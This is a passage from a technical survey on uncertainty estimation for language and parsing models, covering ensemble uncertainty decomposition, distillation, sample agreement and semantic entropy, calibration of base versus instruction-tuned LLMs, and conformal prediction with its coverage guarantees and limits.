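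The committee's agreement was weaker evidence that a tree was correct when its parsers were trained on larger samples. Two random samples of 13,000 sentences share about a third of their sentences, while two samples of 33,000 share more than four fifths, so parsers trained on the larger samples are more alike. They agreed on more sentences, but the trees they agreed on were less accurate on average.

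### Total, data and model uncertainty

Neural models can differ even if they learn from the same data, because training starts from random weights. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, trained ensembles of ten translation models and six speech recognizers that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If model $m$ gives output $y$ the probability $P_m(y \mid x)$, the ensemble's probability is the average:

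$$\bar{P}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m(y \mid x).$$

If $H[P]$ is the entropy of a distribution $P$, taken over whole outputs instead of single actions, the ensemble's uncertainty splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar{P}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} H[P_m]}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{\Bigl(H[\bar{P}] - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m} H[P_m]\Bigr)}_{\text{model}}.$$

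Data uncertainty comes from the task itself, for example from an ambiguous sentence. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the models have learned, and it is zero when all the models give the same probabilities.

Suppose two parsers each give both readings of the anchovies sentence a probability of 0.5. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is data uncertainty. Now suppose the parsers disagree, with one giving the first reading 0.99 and the other giving it 0.01. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each parser alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are model uncertainty.

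For translations, the sums cover too many possible outputs to compute, so Malinin and Gales estimated them from beam search outputs and divided by length. To test how well each measure found errors, they gradually replaced outputs with human ones, starting with the most uncertain, and recorded how fast average quality rose. Their scale runs from 0, which is no better than replacing outputs at random, to 100, which is as good as knowing each output's true quality.

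| Task | Best measure of total uncertainty | Best measure of model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, clean audiobooks | 65.9 | 61.0 |
| Speech, meetings | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| English to German | 45.8 | 28.9 |
| English to French | 39.0 | 32.4 |

Total uncertainty was better than disagreement among the models at finding errors in every case. The best measure of it was the average negative log-probability per token of the chosen output, calculated from the ensemble's averaged probabilities. Disagreement alone does not reveal errors on inputs that are equally hard for all the models. The lower results for translation are partly due to BLEU, since a good translation may share few words with the reference.

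These figures compare measures from the same ensemble, so they don't show how much better the ensemble detects errors than a single model does. The ensemble was more accurate than a single model, reducing the word error rate on clean audiobooks from 5.6% to 4.2%.

Model uncertainty was more useful for recognizing unfamiliar input. When Malinin and Gales shuffled the words of English sentences before giving them to the English-to-German ensemble, model uncertainty separated shuffled sentences from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.97. No measure of total uncertainty exceeded 0.85.

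### Putting an ensemble into one model

Running ten models takes about ten times as much computation as running one. Distillation avoids this by training one model to imitate both the ensemble's averaged probabilities and the correct answers. Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020) tested this in *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, using nine models for finding names and seven for translation. For each position in the translation data, they saved only the ensemble's 64 most probable tokens, which took 64 gigabytes instead of about 17 terabytes for the full vocabulary.

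The table shows calibration errors in percent, with accuracy in brackets (F1 for names and BLEU for translation).

| Task | Single model | Ensemble | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, English | 5.5 (91.1) | 3.0 (91.7) | 3.3 (91.5) |
| Names, German | 8.5 (81.7) | 4.3 (83.5) | 5.7 (82.9) |
| English to German | 3.7 (27.1) | 1.0 (28.7) | 1.1 (28.3) |
| German to English | 4.9 (30.6) | 1.5 (32.7) | 1.5 (31.8) |

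The distilled models kept most of the improvement in calibration and some of the improvement in accuracy. But all these calibration errors are for single tokens, so they don't show whether the probability of a whole translation is calibrated. A distilled model of this kind also produces only one set of probabilities, so you can't tell from it whether the original models disagreed.

Averaging improves calibration only if the individual models are overconfident. Reich and colleagues found that translation models trained with label smoothing were underconfident, and combining seven of them raised the English-to-German calibration error from 3.5% to 6.8%. Where examples with known answers are available, ordinary recalibration can calibrate a single model about as well as an ensemble. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a single German name finder to 4.1%, compared with 4.3% for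 the ensemble, but it could not make the model's labels more accurate.

### Ten answers to one question

A language model can produce a committee of answers by itself, because each random sample may be different. Counting identical texts would miss most of the agreement, so the usual method groups answers that mean the same. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets these made-up answers:

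| Meaning | Samples | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (twice), "It's Canberra." (twice), "The capital is Canberra.", "Canberra, in the ACT" | 6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (twice), "The capital is Sydney." | 3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 1 |

The answer comes from the largest group, and the confidence is that group's share of the ten samples, 0.6. No exact text appears more than twice, so without grouping the confidence would be 0.2. The share has a standard error of about 0.15, so another ten samples could easily give 0.5 or 0.7. With fifty samples, the standard error would be about 0.07.

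Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses all the groups. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, it is

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c).$$

For the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If the four wrong answers had named four different cities, the confidence would still be 0.6, but the semantic entropy would rise to 1.77 bits. In their 2026 paper on miscalibration, Hu and colleagues write that confidence in a specific answer helps a user decide whether to accept it, while uncertainty over all the answers helps a system decide whether to abstain or look something up.

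Measuring agreement also requires a way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues' method groups two answers if a separate model predicts that each implies the other. For database queries, a program can group those that return the same rows, but queries with different meanings sometimes do so too, which is also a risk when the program grades queries by their results. Separating equivalent answers makes the confidence too low, and grouping different ones makes it too high.

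### How training on tokens can calibrate meanings

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly teach a language model to give "Canberra" answers the right total share. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why that share can still be calibrated in base models, which have only learned to predict the next token of existing text.

Suppose that on all questions where a model's largest group has a share of 0.7, that group is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the share to 0.6, without changing the relative probabilities of the wordings within any group, would reduce the average training loss on these questions by

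$$(-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3) - (-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.023.$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss. They then assume that training a base model finds the easy improvements. They have not proved this assumption for real language models, though it is plausible and related theorems support it.

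The remaining question is whether the improvement is easy for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Canberra" answers less common, it must change its probabilities from the first token on. Let $g$ be the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model writes a given token next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by

$$1 + (r - 1)\,g$$

and rescales the results to sum to one. Moving the share from 0.7 to 0.6 requires $r = 0.643$. If the first token is "Canberra", $g$ is 1 and the token's probability falls by 14%. If it is "Sydney", $g$ is 0 and the probability rises by 33%. "The" could begin either answer, so if its $g$ is 0.7, its probability stays the same and the model makes the correction later in the sentence.

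The calculation is simple for a model that already has a good estimate of $g$. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a model will be calibrated when it can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. It can make this estimate without identifying the right answer.

They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model five worked examples and collected 50 answers to every question. The questions came from two collections of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or in a full sentence. Larger or more accurate base models were no better calibrated than smaller or less accurate ones.

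Reasoning before answering made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. On a set of mostly competition-level problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B had calibration errors of 0.017 and 0.031 in the two direct styles, but 0.203 when it reasoned first. This fits the theory, since a model that needs several steps to solve a problem can't predict its answer at the first token.

The base models that reasoned were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often no more than a modest majority of the samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples gave the right answer to every question and the other 20 gave various wrong answers, the confidence would always be 0.6 and the accuracy 100%. Choosing the most common answer would still give the right answer each time, but the confidence score would be too low.

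In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small additions to five Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. The models that were hard to train for this, mainly those that reasoned before answering, were also the poorly calibrated ones. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to detect likely poor calibration before marking any outputs.

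### What further training changes

Most people use models that developers have trained further to follow instructions. This training often rewards preferred or correct answers rather than matching the probabilities of text, so the theory no longer predicts calibration. In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, many such models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Qwen3-8B's instruction-following version had a calibration error of at least 0.126 in every answering style on the competition problems.

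A comparison of three related versions of Mistral-7B helps isolate the cause. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained with the same kind of loss to imitate example answers. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much less well calibrated. One family of models isn't enough to settle the question, but the result matches the theory.

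Hu and colleagues, reviewing similar evidence, report that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens calibration, and that each successive stage of training for helpfulness makes a model's outputs less varied. Less variety raises agreement whether or not the answers are right. They also report that GPT-4o, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. Sampling would give 7 a confidence of about 0.6, although the question has no correct answer and the agreement comes only from the model's tendency to pick 7.

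### Confidence under different wording

A useful confidence score should stay the same when only the wording of a request changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten kinds of confidence score on 11 language models, including token probabilities, stated confidence and classifiers that read the models' internal vectors. They reworded instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and compared the scores for answers with the same meaning. On two sets of factual questions, the scores' standard deviation across ten instructions averaged 0.01 to 0.11, depending on the method.

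This is reassuring about small changes to instructions. It doesn't show what happens when someone rewords the question itself, because Xia and colleagues kept the questions fixed to avoid changing their meaning.

Some of this stability came from scores that hardly depended on the answer. Xia and colleagues also measured how much more a score differed between answers with different meanings than between paraphrases of one answer. The average was at most 0.25 for every method and below 0.1 for most. It was 0.00 for one classifier, which read only the question and so gave "Canberra" and "Sydney" the same confidence.

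Ordinary tests can miss this fault. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave every answer a confidence equal to the chance of answering that question correctly, whatever the answer was. The calibration error was only 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83, because easy questions got higher scores than hard ones. Such a score could help a user decide which questions to check, but it couldn't help them choose between two answers to the same question.

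Xia and colleagues left out confidence based on agreement between samples because their own tests also compare several samples. They point out that this measure has a similar weakness, since two contradictory answers get the same confidence if they appear equally often.

### When all the answers share a mistake

If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.99, ten samples will all agree on it about 90% of the time, and more samples won't reveal the mistake.

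Separately trained models can share mistakes too. When Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to their English-to-German ensemble, it often copied the words into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was usually lower for the French input than for normal English input, with an AUROC of at most 0.27 for detecting the French. The best measure of disagreement reached 0.81, so the models still differed enough to give some warning. German input to an English-to-French ensemble was harder to detect, and the best measure of disagreement reached only 0.68. Several others scored below 0.5, so by those measures the models tended to disagree less about the German than about English.

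In Keith and colleagues' parsing test, 3.1% of the arcs that appeared in all 100 sampled trees were wrong. Neither Nakkiran and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues report the comparable figure for language models, which would be the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test any models on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, but they expect that models may be miscalibrated on it. Their theory predicts calibration only for questions and answers like those in the training text, and they judge that TruthfulQA doesn't meet this condition.

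Good overall calibration can hide such failures, as it can with a parser's articles and prepositions. Suppose a model's outputs agree on each of 1,000 questions, 20 of which concern misconceptions that it always repeats. If it gets the other 980 right, its answers are 98% accurate and its calibration error is 0.02. But a user who asks about one of the misconceptions will get a wrong answer every time, with a confidence of 1.0.

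## Guarantees for sets of outputs and for abstaining

A confidence score that did well on past outputs may still mislead on new ones, and none of the methods covered so far limits how often this happens. Conformal prediction returns a set of outputs instead of one output with a probability, and it guarantees how often the set will contain the correct answer. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s.

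### From scores to sets

The developer chooses a target of $1-\alpha$, such as 90%, and collects $n$ examples with known answers that the model did not learn from. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, then has three steps:

1. Score the correct answer to each held-out example by how much it would surprise the model. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, gives $s(x,y) = 1 - p(y \mid x)$ as a common choice.
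2. Sort these scores and take the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new input, return every output whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 held-out examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 900th smallest score, because 0.9 × 1,000 is 900. If this score is 0.70 for a tagger, the tagger returns every tag with a probability of at least 0.30. It might return both "adjective" and "noun" for *social* in "social media", but it would return a single tag for *the*.

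The correct answer for the new input has a score too. If the new example comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the correct answer. In general, if no scores are tied,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

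where $C(X_{n+1})$ is the set for the new input. This probability is called coverage, a different quantity from the coverage in a risk-coverage curve, which is the share of outputs a user accepts. The lower bound assumes only that the $n+1$ examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The sample does need to be large enough. With nine examples and a target of 95%, the formula asks for the tenth smallest of nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible output.

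The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the argument uses only their order. Applying the same increasing function to all of them would leave every set unchanged. Scores that rank outputs badly still give the same coverage, but the sets are larger. A tagger that scored its 47 tags at random would have to return about 42 tags per word to reach 90% coverage.

Good part-of-speech taggers need only small sets of tags. In *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021), the sets reached their target coverage, and with a 95% target many of them held one tag or none. Empty sets appear when a tagger is right more often than the target requires, because the threshold can then exclude even the most probable tag.

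### Leaving parts of the output blank

A 20-word sentence has about $5 \times 10^{24}$ possible trees. A set that ruled out all but one in a billion would still contain five million billion of them, too many for anyone to read. Making a separate set for each token doesn't solve this, because coverage for tokens doesn't guarantee that the whole sequence is correct, as Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) point out in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*.

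One remedy is to describe a large set compactly, by leaving part of an output unspecified. A parser could return the tree for the anchovies sentence with the head of *with* left blank. Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, did this for programs and database queries. In one example, a system had to count car models made in the USA, but its query left out one of the tables it needed. Their method replaced the doubtful parts with holes:

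`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS t1 JOIN ?? ON ?? WHERE t1.countryname = "usa"`

Each hole can hold any text that makes the query valid, so this partial query represents a huge set of queries that includes the gold query.

To build such a set, the method breaks the system's query into a tree of nested clauses and uses token probabilities to find the doubtful ones. It then prepares increasingly cautious versions of the query, each keeping all the holes of the one before and removing no more than its level of caution requires. Finally, it checks how often the gold query fits each version on held-out questions, and picks the least cautious level with a low enough error rate.

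Khakhar and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee than the formula above, which averages over all the held-out samples a developer might have drawn. With one particular sample of 999, the true coverage usually falls within about a point of 90%, on either side. Their guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" or PAC, is

$$P_Z\Bigl[P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\epsilon\Bigr] \ge 1-\delta,$$

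where the outer probability is over the held-out sample $Z$. For 90% coverage with $\delta = 0.01$, the sets may miss the correct answer for fewer than 80 of the 999 held-out examples, compared with 99 under the ordinary method.

The sets met their targets, but only by leaving out much of the code. The SQL system's first answer was right about 70% of the time. To raise coverage to at least 85%, Khakhar and colleagues had to remove about 45% of the nodes in SQL queries and about 55% in Python programs. Allowing more than one hole made little difference. Listing several complete candidates instead of using holes raised coverage only slightly above that of the first answer.

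*Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) generalized the idea to any collection of sets that a user finds easy to read. One test question was when a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the answer was 1979. An ordinary conformal set contained six scattered years. With up to four intervals and a permitted error rate of 10%, the new method returned 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019. With only one interval, it had to return 1979–2019. At a permitted error rate of 20%, both versions missed 1979. The sets were wide because the underlying language model answered only about a third of such questions correctly.

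When labels form a hierarchy, a set can also be described compactly, for example as "dog" instead of a long list of breeds. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) found in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* that sets contain fewer labels when they can combine several branches of the hierarchy, but these sets are harder to describe and compute. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) extends the approach to hierarchies in which a label can have several parents.

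### Sampling until the set is good enough

Where outputs are free text, a system can build its set from samples. If each sample had an independent 30% chance of being right, seven samples would contain at least one right answer 92% of the time. Real samples are not independent, and their chance of being right varies between questions. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) therefore fitted a stopping rule to held-out examples. Their system draws outputs one at a time and discards any that are too improbable or too similar to one already in the set. It stops once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or after 20 samples.

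This rule has thresholds for probability, similarity and stopping. Quach and colleagues test many combinations on the held-out examples and keep those with strong statistical evidence that the error rate is below the target. If no combination passes, the system abstains. That can easily happen with a low target, because no threshold can help when 20 samples rarely include a correct answer.

On chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, the average error rate never exceeded the target. For trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half the size of those from a rule that counted samples. But the guarantee is only that the set contains at least one acceptable output, and the user still has to find it. The guarantee also depends on how outputs are judged acceptable. An X-ray report, for example, counted as acceptable if another program extracted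 the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto's method returns a single text, but removing details from an answer has the same effect as enlarging a set, because a vaguer statement is true in more circumstances. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true wherever in Kentucky he was born.

Their method splits an answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. For each held-out answer, it finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims. It then takes the usual quantile of these cutoffs and, in a new answer, deletes every claim that scores below that quantile. With GPT-4, this raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

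Deleting claims works badly when they depend on one another, as the steps of a proof do. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues found in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) that at targets of 60% or more, deletion very often left mathematics answers incomplete.

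They proposed choosing among complete answers instead. Their system generates 20 answers, multiplies the claim scores within each, and discards answers whose product is below a calibrated threshold. It then picks at random from the remaining answers and a refusal, which has a fixed weight of 0.1. The system refuses 10% of the time if all 20 answers remain and 69% of the time if only one does.

Both methods met their targets. On mathematics, the answers Emmenegger and colleagues' system gave were more often complete, increasingly so at higher targets. On biographies, the language model used to judge usefulness rated a heavily cut text above a refusal. The same model also labeled which claims were true, so the guarantee is strictly about agreement with its labels.

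### Answering only when the error rate is low enough

A refusal counts as correct under these guarantees, and so does an answer with every claim deleted. Suppose a system refuses half of all questions and just meets a target of 90% correct. The 10% it gets wrong are all among the half it answers, so 20% of its answers are wrong.

Selective prediction controls that second number. The system answers only if its score $s$ is at least a threshold $t$, and the developer chooses $t$ so that

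$$P(\text{wrong} \mid s \ge t) \le \epsilon.$$

A developer could read a threshold off the risk-coverage curve for the held-out examples, but the threshold that looks best may have a low error rate there by luck. To guard against this, Quach and colleagues test a threshold by calculating how likely an error rate this low would be if the true rate were above $\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and 500 held-out outputs pass a threshold. The threshold is acceptable at the 95% confidence level if at most 16 of them (3.2%) are wrong. With 17 errors, the evidence is too weak. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the developer can fix a list in advance, test from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure.

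*Precision-biased Parsing and High-Quality Parse Selection* (Goldberg and Elhadad, 2012) describes a dependency parser that can decline to choose a word's head. A combination of several parsers chose heads for 84% of words, and more than 96% of those heads were correct. Goldberg and Elhadad also selected over a third of the trees in a collection, and 97% of the heads in those trees were correct. These are measured accuracies, so bounding the error rate would still require a test like the one above.

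### Venn-Abers predictors

A related method, described in *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors* (Giovannotti, 2022), returns two probabilities for a yes-or-no event, such as "this tree is fully correct". It adds the new output to the held-out examples as if it were wrong, fits an isotonic regression, and reads off the new output's probability, $p_0$. It then repeats the steps as if the output were right, which gives $p_1$. One of the two assumptions is true, and the probability from that regression is perfectly calibrated if the examples are exchangeable, but the user doesn't know which one it is.

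In the made-up parser from earlier, 4 of the 20 trees with a confidence of 0.90 were correct. For another tree with that confidence, $p_0$ is 4/21, or 0.19, and $p_1$ is 5/21, or 0.24. If there had been only two such trees, one of them correct, and no neighbouring scores to pool with them, the pair would have been 0.33 and 0.67. A wide gap therefore warns the user that few examples support the estimate, which a single probability can't do. For a decision that needs one number, the usual formula is

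$$p = \frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1},$$

which gives 0.23 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second.

Giovannotti tested this on four language models trained to classify sentences as grammatical or not. Their calibration errors fell from a little over 10% to between 2.5% and 3.1%. On a much larger set of question pairs, where the task was to decide whether both questions meant the same thing, the errors fell from 6–7% to about 0.5%. Accuracy changed little.

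### An average over inputs

Coverage of 90% is an average over the sets a procedure returns, so a particular set may be more or less likely than that to contain the correct output. For example, the same procedure can return an empty set, which cannot contain the correct output, and a set of all possible outputs, which must contain it.

As with calibration, a good average can hide poor coverage for a group of inputs. Suppose 80% of the sentences in a collection are short and 20% are long. If a parser's sets contain the correct tree for 99% of the short sentences and 54% of the long ones, overall coverage is 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of all patients but for none under 25.

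What each patient would like is coverage for people exactly like them:

$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

No useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues credit the proof to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. The proof covers numerical predictions from inputs that never repeat exactly. In that setting, intervals with this guarantee would have infinite average length at almost every input.

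To see why, suppose a method returns a short interval for some patient. Now imagine a world that is identical except that patients almost exactly like this one have completely different outcomes. If that group is small enough, the held-out examples almost certainly include nobody from it. The method then receives the same data in both worlds and returns the same interval, which is wrong in the second. To be safe in every such world, it must allow for any outcome at all. (It could also return every outcome 90% of the time and nothing the other 10%, which satisfies the formula but is useless.)

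The theorem doesn't strictly apply to parsing, because sentences can repeat. But most long sentences never appear in a held-out sample, and without assumptions that link them to other sentences, the same problem arises.

### Guarantees for groups

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would affect at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%, of its members. But 99.5% intervals are usually much wider than 95% ones.

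They proved that no method can do essentially better. Let $\delta$ be the smallest share of the population that counts as a group, and let $L_P(c)$ be the shortest average length that gives coverage $c$ when the distribution $P$ is fully known. Any method with the group guarantee has an average length of at least

$$\inf_{0 \le k \le 1} \frac{1-\alpha}{1-k\alpha}\, L_P(1-k\alpha\delta).$$

With $k = 1$, this is the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of $k$ correspond to wider intervals mixed with some empty ones.

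The guarantee is difficult to meet because it must hold for every group. If no two inputs are identical, one possible group contains only the people in the sample whose outcomes were unusual. The intervals therefore have to include even the most unusual 10% of outcomes 95% of the time.

A guarantee is still possible for groups chosen in advance. For separate groups, such as short and long sentences, the developer calculates each group's threshold from its own held-out examples. With 99 held-out long sentences and a target of 90%, the threshold for long sentences is the 90th smallest of their scores. If groups overlap, the method uses the most cautious threshold of any group the input belongs to, with a small correction. If the collection of groups is too rich for the number of held-out examples, the method is no better than the crude solution.

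*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) controls an $L^k$ norm (a kind of average) of the coverage at individual inputs, instead of requiring the target coverage at each one.

### When inputs drift

All these guarantees can fail when new inputs differ from the held-out ones, and so can fitted maps from scores to probabilities. If the share of long sentences in the earlier example rises from 20% to 60%, overall coverage drops from 90% to 72%, even though the parser does as well as before on each kind of sentence.

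Separate thresholds for short and long sentences would prevent this failure. When developers know how the mix of inputs has changed, they can also give more weight to held-out examples of the kinds that have become more common. Neither remedy helps if the long sentences become harder, for example because they now come from legal contracts instead of newspapers. Developers then need newly marked examples. They also need them after updating the parser, because the old threshold was calculated from the old parser's scores.
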